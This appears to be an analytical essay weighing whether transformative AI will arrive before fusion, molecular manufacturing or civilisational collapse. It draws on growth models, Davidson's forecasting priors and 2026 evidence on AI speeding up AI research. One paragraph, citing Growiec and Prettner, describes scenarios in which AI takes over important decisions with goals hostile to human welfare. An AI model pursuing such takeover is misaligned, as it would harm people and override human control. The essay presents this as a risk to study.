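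Charles Jones works out how a shrinking population would affect growth in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). Suppose that productivity initially grows by 2% a year, and that its growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. If that number shrinks by 1% a year, productivity grows by 2% in the first year, 1.98% in the second, 1.96% in the third, and so on. Because these rates have a finite sum, productivity approaches a ceiling of e^(g/η) times its starting level, where g is the initial growth rate and η is the rate at which the number of researchers shrinks.

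If ideas also become harder to find, the ceiling is much lower:

final productivity ÷ initial productivity = (1 + φ·g/η)^(1/φ)

As before, φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Bloom's estimate implies a φ of about 3.1. Starting from growth of 2% a year, the two formulas give:

| Yearly fall in population | Ceiling if ideas stay as easy to find | Ceiling if ideas get harder to find |
|---|---|---|
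| 0.5% | 55 times today's productivity | 2.3 times |
| 1% | 7.4 times | 1.9 times |
| 2% | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |

With Bloom's estimate, productivity would never double if the population shrank by 1% a year. If the decline began in 2056, growth from new ideas would already be down to about 0.4% by 2100, compared with 1.3% if ideas stayed as easy to find. Jones calls the long-run outcome an "empty planet", where living standards level off while the population gradually disappears. He also finds that a society can become trapped in this outcome by waiting too long to encourage larger families.

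These calculations assume that the same fraction of people always do research. That is pessimistic, because most of the world's talented children never get the chance to become scientists. Raising the fraction tenfold would offset a 1% yearly decline in population for about 230 years. Even then, the number of researchers would only stay constant, and growth would continue to slow as new ideas became harder to find.

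Stagnation could also make a later collapse more dangerous. Geruso and Spears (2023) argue that a small population could die out from a threat that a larger one would survive. An epidemic that killed all but one person in a thousand would leave nine million survivors in a population of nine billion, but only a hundred thousand in a population of a hundred million.

### What the charts can show

Karnofsky includes collapse among his three futures, but he says it "isn't suggested by the charts". He is right that nothing on a chart of world output looks like the start of a collapse, but the chart is weak evidence against one. It adds all regions together, so the fall of Rome barely appears, and its early entries are so far apart that a collapse lasting several centuries could fit between two of them. No one could ever draw a chart that includes human extinction. The most important dangers are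 also new. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, and if nuclear war had a 1% chance of happening each year, there would still be a 44% chance of avoiding it for that long.

The charts are also weaker evidence of an explosion than he implies. Past acceleration points to further acceleration only if its cause is still operating. Population growth also accelerated until its rate peaked in 1968. Growth in world output has slowed too, from about 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% now.

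We can't tell from past growth whether stagnation or explosive growth comes next, because growth theory can fit both to the same history. If more people meant more ideas for thousands of years, growth stagnates when the number of researchers shrinks and explodes when machines can do their work. Without such machines, the theory points to a slowdown. Past growth is even less informative about collapse. Rapid growth made nuclear weapons and engineered viruses possible, but the probability that someone uses them depends on governments, laboratories and luck, which output figures don't measure.

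## Which change comes first

Calling AI the next great change means claiming that it will come before any other. The chance of that depends on the other possible changes as much as on AI. AI could be almost certain to transform the world by 2200 and still come second, if a revolution in biotechnology or a nuclear war happened first. It could also be unlikely to transform the world this century and still be the most likely to come first, if every other great change were even less likely.

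### A race between several events

Statisticians call this a problem of competing hazards, because each event has its own hazard rate, like the yearly risk that a state ends. If every possible change has a constant hazard rate, and none of them affects the others, then

chance that AI comes first = AI's rate ÷ sum of all the rates

Suppose AI has a 2% chance of arriving each year and the only other possible change has a 1% chance. Out of 10,000 imaginary worlds where neither has happened, about 200 get AI in the coming year and about 100 get the other change. The remaining 9,700 face the same odds the following year. AI therefore comes first in about two thirds of the worlds, however long the first change takes to arrive.

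The formula does not predict when either change will happen. If both rates were a hundred times lower, AI would still have a two-thirds chance of coming first, but the average wait for the first change would be about 3,300 years instead of 33.

Changes in the rates over time can greatly affect which change is likely to come first. Suppose that AI and a rival each have a rate of 5% a year, but the rival cannot arrive in the next 20 years because engineers still have to build and test a pilot plant. AI has a 64% chance of arriving during those 20 years. If it doesn't, it has an even chance of coming first after that, so its total chance of coming first is 82%.

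### Forecasting from years of failure

A forecaster still needs a rate for each change. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, gives a method for estimating this rate for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The figures Karnofsky cites for the burden of proof come from this report. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began with a meeting at Dartmouth College, and who has since heard only how much effort people put into AI each year and that no one has yet built AGI.

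Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession, the 1/(n + 2) rule that Ord used in his debate with MacAskill. Applied to 64 years of failure, it implies a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given AI researchers a 50% chance of success in their very first year and a 91% chance within ten. No sensible person would have been so confident about such an ambitious project, so Davidson replaces the rule with

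chance for the next year = 1/(n + 1/p)

where p is the chance that the first year of work would succeed. (His general version has another setting for how quickly failure should discourage us. This is the version he mostly uses.) If p is 1/300, the chance starts at 1 in 300 and falls to 1 in 400 after a century of failure. Success within the first 299 years is as likely as not.

The result depends on the choice of p. Davidson considers values from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable and takes 1/300 as his central estimate. His main evidence is a list of 11 other ambitious projects in science and engineering that succeeded, in a median time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he cautiously gives a project like AGI a 25% chance of success in its first century, which corresponds to a p of 1/300. He also considers famous mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being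 solved in any given year, though he doubts that they resemble AGI. He describes all these arguments as fairly weak.

With a p of 1/300 and a start in 1956, the rule gives only a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson's headline figures of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100 come from combining it with two other ways of counting attempts. In one, an attempt is each 1% increase in the total years of work researchers have put into AI, and in the other, each 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. Both quantities have grown quickly, so the coming years contain many attempts, and the chances by 2036 rise to 8% and 15% respectively. He also gives an initial 10% probability to AGI being impossible. He calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if nobody had built AGI by 2025, and by his definition nobody had.

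One objection is that discoveries build on one another, so each year of research is not an independent draw. Davidson tested models in which AGI needs several steps in a fixed order. In the early decades, these models gave much lower chances of AGI than the simple rule did, but after about fifty years their yearly chances were within a factor of two of the rule's. Someone who knows only that AGI has not arrived yet cannot tell how many steps remain.

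This answers the objection about steps, but the method still leaves out evidence about how close researchers are to succeeding. Davidson acknowledges that some people will consider this evidence the most important, and he intends his figures as a starting point to be revised in light of it.

### AI, fusion and molecular manufacturing

The rule isn't specific to AI, so it can also give rates for rival technologies. Davidson did not make this comparison, which needs only a start date for each technology. A reasonable date for fusion power is 1951, when the astronomer Lyman Spitzer started a fusion project at Princeton. A reasonable date for molecular manufacturing is 1986, when Drexler published *Engines of Creation*. The last three columns show the chance of success in the next year for three values of p.

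| Technology | Start | Years without success by 2026 | p = 1/100 | p = 1/300 | p = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1956 | 70 | 0.59% | 0.27% | 0.09% |
| Fusion power | 1951 | 75 | 0.57% | 0.27% | 0.09% |
| Molecular manufacturing | 1986 | 40 | 0.71% | 0.29% | 0.10% |

At Davidson's central value, all three rates are close to 0.3% a year, and AI's rate is about a third of their sum. The chance that at least one of the three changes arrives by 2100 is 43%. The chance that AI arrives by 2100 and comes first is therefore about 14%.

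This near-tie follows almost automatically from using the same p for every change. With a p of 1/300, every denominator includes 300, so a difference of a few decades in the start dates barely matters. Differences in p matter much more. If AI has a p of 1/100 and its rivals 1/1,000, AI has a 76% chance of coming first. If those values are swapped, its chance is 7%. Both values of p are within the range that Davidson considers reasonable for AGI.

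Giving all three technologies the same p is also hard to justify. Molecular manufacturing gets the highest rate because people have been failing at it for the shortest time, even though far fewer researchers work on it. Davidson chose 1/300 for AGI partly because a serious scientific field is trying to build it and most relevant experts think it is possible. He warns that forecasts for other goals need their own inputs. A forecast for turning lead into gold, for example, should have a much earlier start date, few researchers and perhaps a high probability that the goal is impossible.

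Counting effort instead of years would favour AI. A field that had kept the same number of researchers for 75 years would add about 1.3% to its total effort in the next year. On Davidson's preferred measure, AI research was growing by about 11% a year, so it would add about 11% to its total. If each 1% increase counts as one attempt, AI would have about eight times as many attempts in that year.

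In the table, the arrival of a technology also counts as a radical change, which it may not be. A fusion plant that sold electricity at ordinary prices would barely change world growth. To correct for this, we can multiply each technology's rate by the chance that it would lead to a radical change. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is 1 in 2 for AI, 1 in 4 for molecular manufacturing and 1 in 20 for fusion. AI's share then rises from a third to 61%.

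Better evidence about AI could have a larger effect. If it raised AI's rate to 5% a year and left the other two at about 0.3% each, AI would have about a 90% chance of coming first and a 98% chance of arriving by 2100. Someone who thinks AI is clearly next is therefore probably relying on a high rate for AI, which the years of failure alone don't justify.

### What AI is doing for other sciences

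All these calculations assume that the technologies don't affect one another. But researchers in biology, materials science and fusion already use AI, and today's AI could speed up their work enough for one of AI's rivals to arrive before transformative AI does.

A survey cited by Aiken (2026) found that 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools in their work in 2025, up from 37% in 2024. AI's most famous scientific result is in biology, where Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, calls problems like this one "root node" bottlenecks because many other problems depend on them. Stanford HAI (2026) finds that the clearest breakthroughs have come in fields with plenty of well-organised data, such as structural biology, chemistry and materials science. Some of AI's main rivals depend on these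 same fields.

The best evidence about ordinary research comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. It draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

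A scientist who does 40 hours of work in 33 gets about 21% more done. If fusion researchers gained that much and progress rose in proportion, fusion's rate would increase from 0.27% to 0.32% a year. If molecular manufacturing gained as much and AI research gained nothing, AI's chance of coming first would fall from about 33% to 28%. This change is modest, and even 21% is probably too high. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* explains that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users. Of those who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

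Saving hours may be the least important effect of AI. Codreanu and colleagues also discuss the possibility that AI is an "invention of a method of invention", which would make productivity grow faster for a long time. Saving an hour each day raises productivity only once, whereas a better method of discovery could improve every later project.

So far, AI has helped scientists more with generating ideas than with testing them. About 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, such as experiments or data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about a quarter. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but someone has to make a protein and test it in a living system to check its predicted function. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford who builds automated research systems, told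 Hall that robots can run some chemistry experiments but that work with animals is much harder to automate. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies the same problem and presents the testing of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders.

How scientists use AI helps explain the imbalance. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. In the accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But these were forecasts by people who had signed up for a special research plan, so they are weak evidence that discovery has already sped up.

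Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions and estimates how much AI could accelerate research in different fields. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that people used Claude mostly for data analysis and writing, and hardly at all for physical research tasks. In the study's economic model, current AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical stage could multiply it by up to 15 or 16. These are scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

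Laboratory work limits how much automation can speed up research, just as some tasks limit the gains from automation in the wider economy. If laboratory work takes half of a project's time, making everything else instantaneous only doubles output. A 16-fold gain is possible only if laboratory work takes no more than about 6% of the time.

This pattern probably makes AI more likely to come first. AI research is largely computer science, so AI systems may speed it up more than they speed up fusion or biotechnology. If AI research doubled its pace while fusion and biotechnology each sped up by 21%, AI's chance of coming first would rise from about 33% to 44%. Testing a new AI method can be a bottleneck too, because it can take a lot of expensive computing, but researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow or for a reactor to be built.

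### When the rivals affect AI

A shortage of energy could slow AI down. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) list energy supply, weak electricity grids, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation among the physical constraints on AI. They expect investment to overcome some of these, and they assume in their model that energy will not hold back growth. If that assumption is wrong, cheaper power might have to come before transformative AI. A breakthrough in solar or fusion power would then make transformative AI likely to arrive sooner, as well as competing with it to be the change that comes first.

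They also mention the reverse, in which advanced AI leads to breakthroughs in fusion power or quantum computing. Those breakthroughs would make computing more plentiful and AI still more capable. Because AI and energy can each speed up the other, separate rates for the two don't describe the race accurately.

Collapse should be included too, because it could happen before AI and prevent it. Suppose that collapse has a 1% chance of happening each year, and that AI and the other two technologies have the rates based on years of failure. AI's chance of coming first then falls from about 33% to 15%. If AI instead has a 5% chance of arriving each year, its chance of coming first falls from 90% to 76%. A higher rate for AI therefore makes it less likely that collapse comes first, unless developing AI faster also makes collapse more likely.

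A collapse could delay AI by decades even if everyone who works on it survived. Training large AI systems takes advanced chips, which are made in specialised factories with suppliers in many countries. After a temporary collapse, survivors might rebuild farms and power stations long before the chip industry. AI could still arrive eventually, but it would be the second great change, after the collapse.

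AI could also come before the catastrophe and cause it. Growiec and Prettner analyse scenarios in which AI takes over the world's important decisions while its goals conflict with human welfare. Extinction could follow at once, or much later, when the AI gains some new ability. Needing the same resources as people, such as energy, would be enough for this to happen, even if the AI were neither conscious nor hostile.

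The order is different if someone uses a weaker AI system to design a dangerous virus, because civilisation might then collapse before anyone builds transformative AI. Growiec and Prettner leave accidents and this kind of misuse out of their analysis, so they conclude that the total risk from AI is higher than the risk they model.

The danger could also affect AI's rate through politics. In their calculations, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction from AI, and might choose not to develop transformative AI at all if some risk remained. Governments that acted on this conclusion would deliberately lower AI's rate, which would leave more time for other technologies or unrelated catastrophes to come first.

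### First to arrive or root cause

"Next" can mean the first change to arrive or the change that sets off the others. People who agree about the rates can still give very different answers depending on which meaning they use.

Suppose again that AI has a rate of 5% a year, and that fusion and molecular manufacturing together have a rate of 0.56%. If AI tools make research on both rivals ten times as productive, their combined rate rises to 5.6%, and the chance that transformative AI arrives first drops from 90% to 47%. But nine tenths of the rivals' new rate exists only because of AI. If we credit that part to AI, there is about a 95% chance that AI causes the first great change.

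| Assumption | Transformative AI arrives first | AI causes the first change |
|---|---|---|
| AI has no effect on its rivals | 90% | 90% |
| AI makes its rivals ten times as likely each year | 47% | 95% |

Epidemiologists use the same reasoning for disease. If smokers get a certain cancer ten times as often as non-smokers, then about nine out of ten cases among smokers would not have occurred without smoking. Epidemiologists can't tell from this which cases those are. Likewise, after a revolution in materials science, people might never agree on whether it would have happened without AI.

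Karnofsky mostly has the second meaning in mind. If the AI he is concerned with, which automates research, came first and later produced a cure for ageing or a molecular factory, he would count those inventions as consequences of AI.

A search for a root cause has no obvious place to stop. AI depends on computer chips, which depend on electricity and precise manufacturing, which depend on the Industrial Revolution. Taken far enough, this reasoning makes steam the root cause of every modern technology, including AI. A more useful test is whether a change would have come much later without AI. A fusion reactor would pass this test if an AI system solved its design after engineers had failed for decades, but a drug that chemists found a month sooner with a chatbot's help would not.

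The same test must apply to AI's own causes. If transformative AI became possible only because cheap solar power made enormous data centres affordable, then energy would be the root cause and AI one of its effects.

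## The evidence about AI itself

Based on their years of failure, AI, fusion and molecular manufacturing had almost the same estimated chance of arriving in the next year, about 0.3%. AI became the clear favourite only when its rate rose to 5%, and nothing in the record of economic growth justifies that rise. The case for the higher rate has to come from what AI systems can do and how fast they are changing.

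### How much of a job AI can do

Under growth theory, any replacement for workers has to meet a high standard, because the tasks it can't do soon hold back everything else. AI is at least meant to meet this standard, whereas a fusion reactor only makes power. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 is as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and answers "almost". His test leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

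The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can finish real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, well enough for a paying client to accept the result. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects to that standard when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newer model still failed about five projects out of six. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this index and two similar ones in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and found the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession.

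Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models averaged 65% in October. By November newer models were available, and Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six tested met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. The six included Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own index of AI capability. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

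These results count against the claim that AI can replace workers now, but they give much better support to the claim that AI is closer to doing so than anything else is. No technique in biotechnology adds a worker within twenty years, and brain emulation has not yet succeeded even for a worm.

### Falling prices and rising spending

David Roodman, who fitted the curve that sends world output to infinity in 2047, has since measured how fast the price of AI is falling. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At this rate it falls 99% in less than two years, while the price of solar panels took about half a century to fall as far. According to a summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative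 technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), the price of AI has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as that of electricity in the century before 1973.

The measure holds the quality of the work fixed, but buyers rarely do. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Over 250 working days, that is $600,000, more than most researchers earn in a year. OpenAI says a switch to more expensive models is one of several possible reasons for the rise. So the AI that people most want for difficult work is still expensive, even though AI at last year's level is becoming almost free.

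Investors also favour AI heavily over its rivals. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, mostly for AI. That is close to what the world invests in solar projects in a year. Private fusion companies had raised less than $10 billion in total by mid-2025, according to the Fusion Industry Association.

I wouldn't put much weight on investors' confidence in AI, since investors in the late 1990s were just as keen on fibre-optic cable that then lay unused for years. What their money buys matters more. Davidson's method counts attempts by effort or computing power, so spending on this scale buys AI many more attempts than fusion gets. A forecaster who has already raised AI's rate for that reason shouldn't raise it again because investors are enthusiastic.

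### AI that helps to build AI

AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. No rival technology has shown signs of speeding up its own development. Solar panels don't help design better ones, and no one has built the molecular factories that might copy themselves.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish tasks for the company's researchers without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished 46% in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The agents finished 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

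OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned to hand over the jobs that agents do well, the success rate could have risen without any improvement in the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". When they discussed ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped to produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The median respondent would rather have lost 40% of their team's staff than the agents.

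At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic weights tasks by the time they would take a person and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

These figures describe activity, and a company could run ten times as many agents without discovering anything sooner. The better test is whether the models improve faster. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It compared several curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit it, a harder test than the close fit that made von Foerster's equation look convincing. But it traced the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method can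 speed up progress whether people or machines thought of it, so the acceleration does not by itself show that AI sped up the research.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to separate AI's contribution to faster AI progress from other causes. A small team spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. On clearly defined tasks, Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of it.

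The uncertainty is larger than that interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether AI caused the speedup. People's own impressions don't settle that question either. In a survey earlier in the year, respondents thought AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR (2026) gave reasons to suspect they were exaggerating.

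It seems likely that AI is speeding up the development of AI at one leading company at least. How much is still very unclear.

### The forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew a far bolder conclusion from METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take it to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). They then ask when a company will have a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so good that the company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI.

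| How they estimate the date | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI helps staff, by their own account | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research work that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the gains in software research from each rise in Epoch's index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
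| Use a simple model by Davidson in which better software alone keeps progress accelerating | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match the 1.7-fold figure | February 2027 |

After weighing these, all of them now think such AI will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI that can beat top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

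The agreement between the dates is less impressive than it seems, because the methods share data from Anthropic and from METR, and an error in either source could move several rows at once. The group has also changed its mind quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that one member's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the spring. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. At that time, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer for November.

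Forecasters should make big revisions when they get strong evidence, but the biggest source of this revision is an estimate that rests on secret data. If the true acceleration is 1.4 and AI accounts for the same share of it, AI's contribution falls from 1.7 to about 1.3, which would be far less surprising. Lifland and his coauthors admit that they published in a hurry and could not confidently explain why their earlier model failed.

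Even someone who doubts their forecast could expect AI to arrive first. A person who gave it only a one in ten chance of being right, and otherwise expected nothing soon, would still put the chance of AI that outperforms experts in the next year or so at about 5%. At that rate, AI would have a 90% chance of arriving before fusion or molecular manufacturing. Its effect on the economy could come much later.

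### From a capable machine to a changed economy

The strongest disagreement is about that delay. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will be transformative and keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit the speed of AI's effects more than the technology will. For example, AI may find promising drugs faster, but those drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials. They want to redesign those trials instead of treating the delay as fixed.

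Kapoor and Narayanan set out a version of this view in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. The history of electricity supports their view. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but by 1920 electric motors supplied only about half of the power in American factories, partly because owners had to rebuild the factories to benefit. If AI eventually made the world ten times richer, but took 40 years to do it, growth would average about 6% a year, which would be extraordinary but only a fifth of the threshold for explosive growth.

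They also doubt that AI can soon automate AI research. Most tests of this use tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Kapoor and his coauthors see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. METR's evidence doesn't resolve this doubt, because it comes largely from tasks with clear answers.

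They are probably right that the effects will lag behind the technology. New firms built around AI could avoid some of the delay, as new factories did with electric motors, but hospitals and building sites will take more than a year to reorganise. A few decades of delay would still leave time for a radical change before 2100. Slow institutions would hold back other technologies too, since a gene therapy has to pass clinical trials and a fusion plant needs a licence, a site and a grid connection. Delay therefore makes an uneventful century more likely relative to one transformed by AI, but has much less effect on the odds between AI and biotechnology or fusion.

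### Nothing yet in the national accounts

World economic growth has not accelerated so far. The International Monetary Fund forecasts growth of 3.1% for 2026, which would be an ordinary rate. American output per hour grew by roughly 2% a year between the end of 2019 and 2025. That is faster than the previous decade's rate of about 1.5%, but slower than the 3% of the decade after 1995, when companies were installing computers and connecting them to the internet.

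William Nordhaus designed the seven tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) to detect an acceleration in growth before it became obvious. In his model, the acceleration depends on whether cheap computing can replace other inputs. If it can, spending on computing makes up a growing share of the economy, and growth speeds up as that share approaches 100%. If it can't, computing's share shrinks as it gets cheaper, as farming's did.

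Nordhaus therefore looked for signs of an acceleration, such as faster growth in productivity and wages. Only two of the tests pointed to one, around 2100, because capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising.

His data ended in 2014, but two of the measures are easy to update roughly. Productivity growth still fails the test because it remains slower than it was around 2000. Labour's share of American business output has dropped from about 63% in 2000 to 53%, so capital's share has kept rising. At that pace, labour's share would take about another 85 years to reach 20%. Most of the drop also came before AI could do much office work, so it is weak evidence about AI.

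This evidence counts little against the claim that AI will transform the economy at some point this century. Ordinary growth in 2026 is almost certain if no radical change is coming. It is also very likely if AI transforms the economy in 2060, because growth would not pick up until AI could do most of the work. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. A prediction that AI will transform the economy by 2030 is more likely to be wrong, and it can be checked soon.

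### Removing the unusual era

The invented percentages from earlier can show how this evidence combines with the growth record. They started with a 4% chance that AI would be the century's main change, a 6% chance that some other radical change would be, and a 90% chance of no radical change. The unusual era was five times as probable given any of the radical changes as given none. Now suppose, with another invented number, that the evidence about AI is ten times as probable if AI will be the main change as it is under any alternative, including no radical change.

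With both kinds of evidence, the 4 becomes 4 × 5 × 10 = 200, the 6 becomes 30, and the 90 stays as it is. Dividing by the total of 320 gives the bottom row of the table. The other rows leave out one kind of evidence or both.

| Evidence included | AI | Other radical changes | No radical change | AI's share of radical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4% | 6% | 90% | 40% |
| The unusual era | 14.3% | 21.4% | 64.3% | 40% |
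| The evidence about AI | 29.4% | 4.4% | 66.2% | 87% |
| Both | 62.5% | 9.4% | 28.1% | 87% |

The unusual era makes a radical change more plausible, while the evidence about AI indicates which change to expect. Without the era, the probability of AI falls from 62.5% to 29.4%, but AI still accounts for 87% of the probability of radical change. Without the evidence about AI, that share returns to the initial guess of 40%.

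The era also matters less as the other evidence gets stronger. If the AI evidence had a factor of 100, AI would reach 94% with the era and 81% without it. Karnofsky's appeal to economic history mattered more in 2021, when a sceptic could reasonably say that AI had achieved little. Someone persuaded by the AI Futures Project in 2026 barely needs it. On the view of Kapoor and his coauthors, AI would make rapid progress on checkable tasks even in a century without a sudden break. A reader who agrees with them should use a factor well below ten, so the era still makes a large difference to that reader's estimate.

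### Counting the same evidence twice

We can multiply the five by the ten only if the ten measures how much evidence AI's progress adds for someone who already knows about the unusual era. The two facts are connected, because only an economy that had grown enormously could build modern AI systems.

A forecaster might arrive at the factor of ten by comparing AI with an uneventful century across every way history might have gone, including histories in which growth never took off. That ten already includes the factor of five from the unusual era, so AI's progress within the era adds only a factor of two. If this progress doesn't favour the rivals over no radical change, the weights become 40 for AI, 30 for the rivals and 90 for no change. AI then has a 25% chance instead of 62.5%, and its share of the chance of radical change is 57% instead of 87%. The forecaster can avoid counting the era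 twice by taking it as given and asking only how surprising the last few years of AI would be under each outcome. AI's usefulness to other sciences lowers the ten a little further, since we might also see impressive AI in 2026 before a revolution in biotechnology.

Growth theory is even easier to count twice. A forecaster might double the era's factor for AI, from five to ten, because AI could multiply workers. Later, on reading that agents finish half of their delegated tasks, the same forecaster might double the factor for the AI evidence for the same reason. Using the argument once raises the probability of AI from 62.5% to 77%. Using it twice raises it to 87%, although the repeated argument adds no new information.

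The main writers in this debate mostly avoid the mistake. Davidson takes his AI dates from other sources and uses growth theory only to ask what would follow. None of the AI Futures Project's methods in the table uses the history of world output. Readers who count these arguments as separate evidence are more likely to go wrong, because the arguments share an assumption. Growth theory predicts an explosion if machines can do researchers' work, and in the AI Futures Project's full model, automated researchers speed up AI in much the same way. Both predictions require the extra researchers to produce ideas faster than ideas get harder to find. If they can't, perhaps because experiments need more computing power than anyone can supply, both forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.
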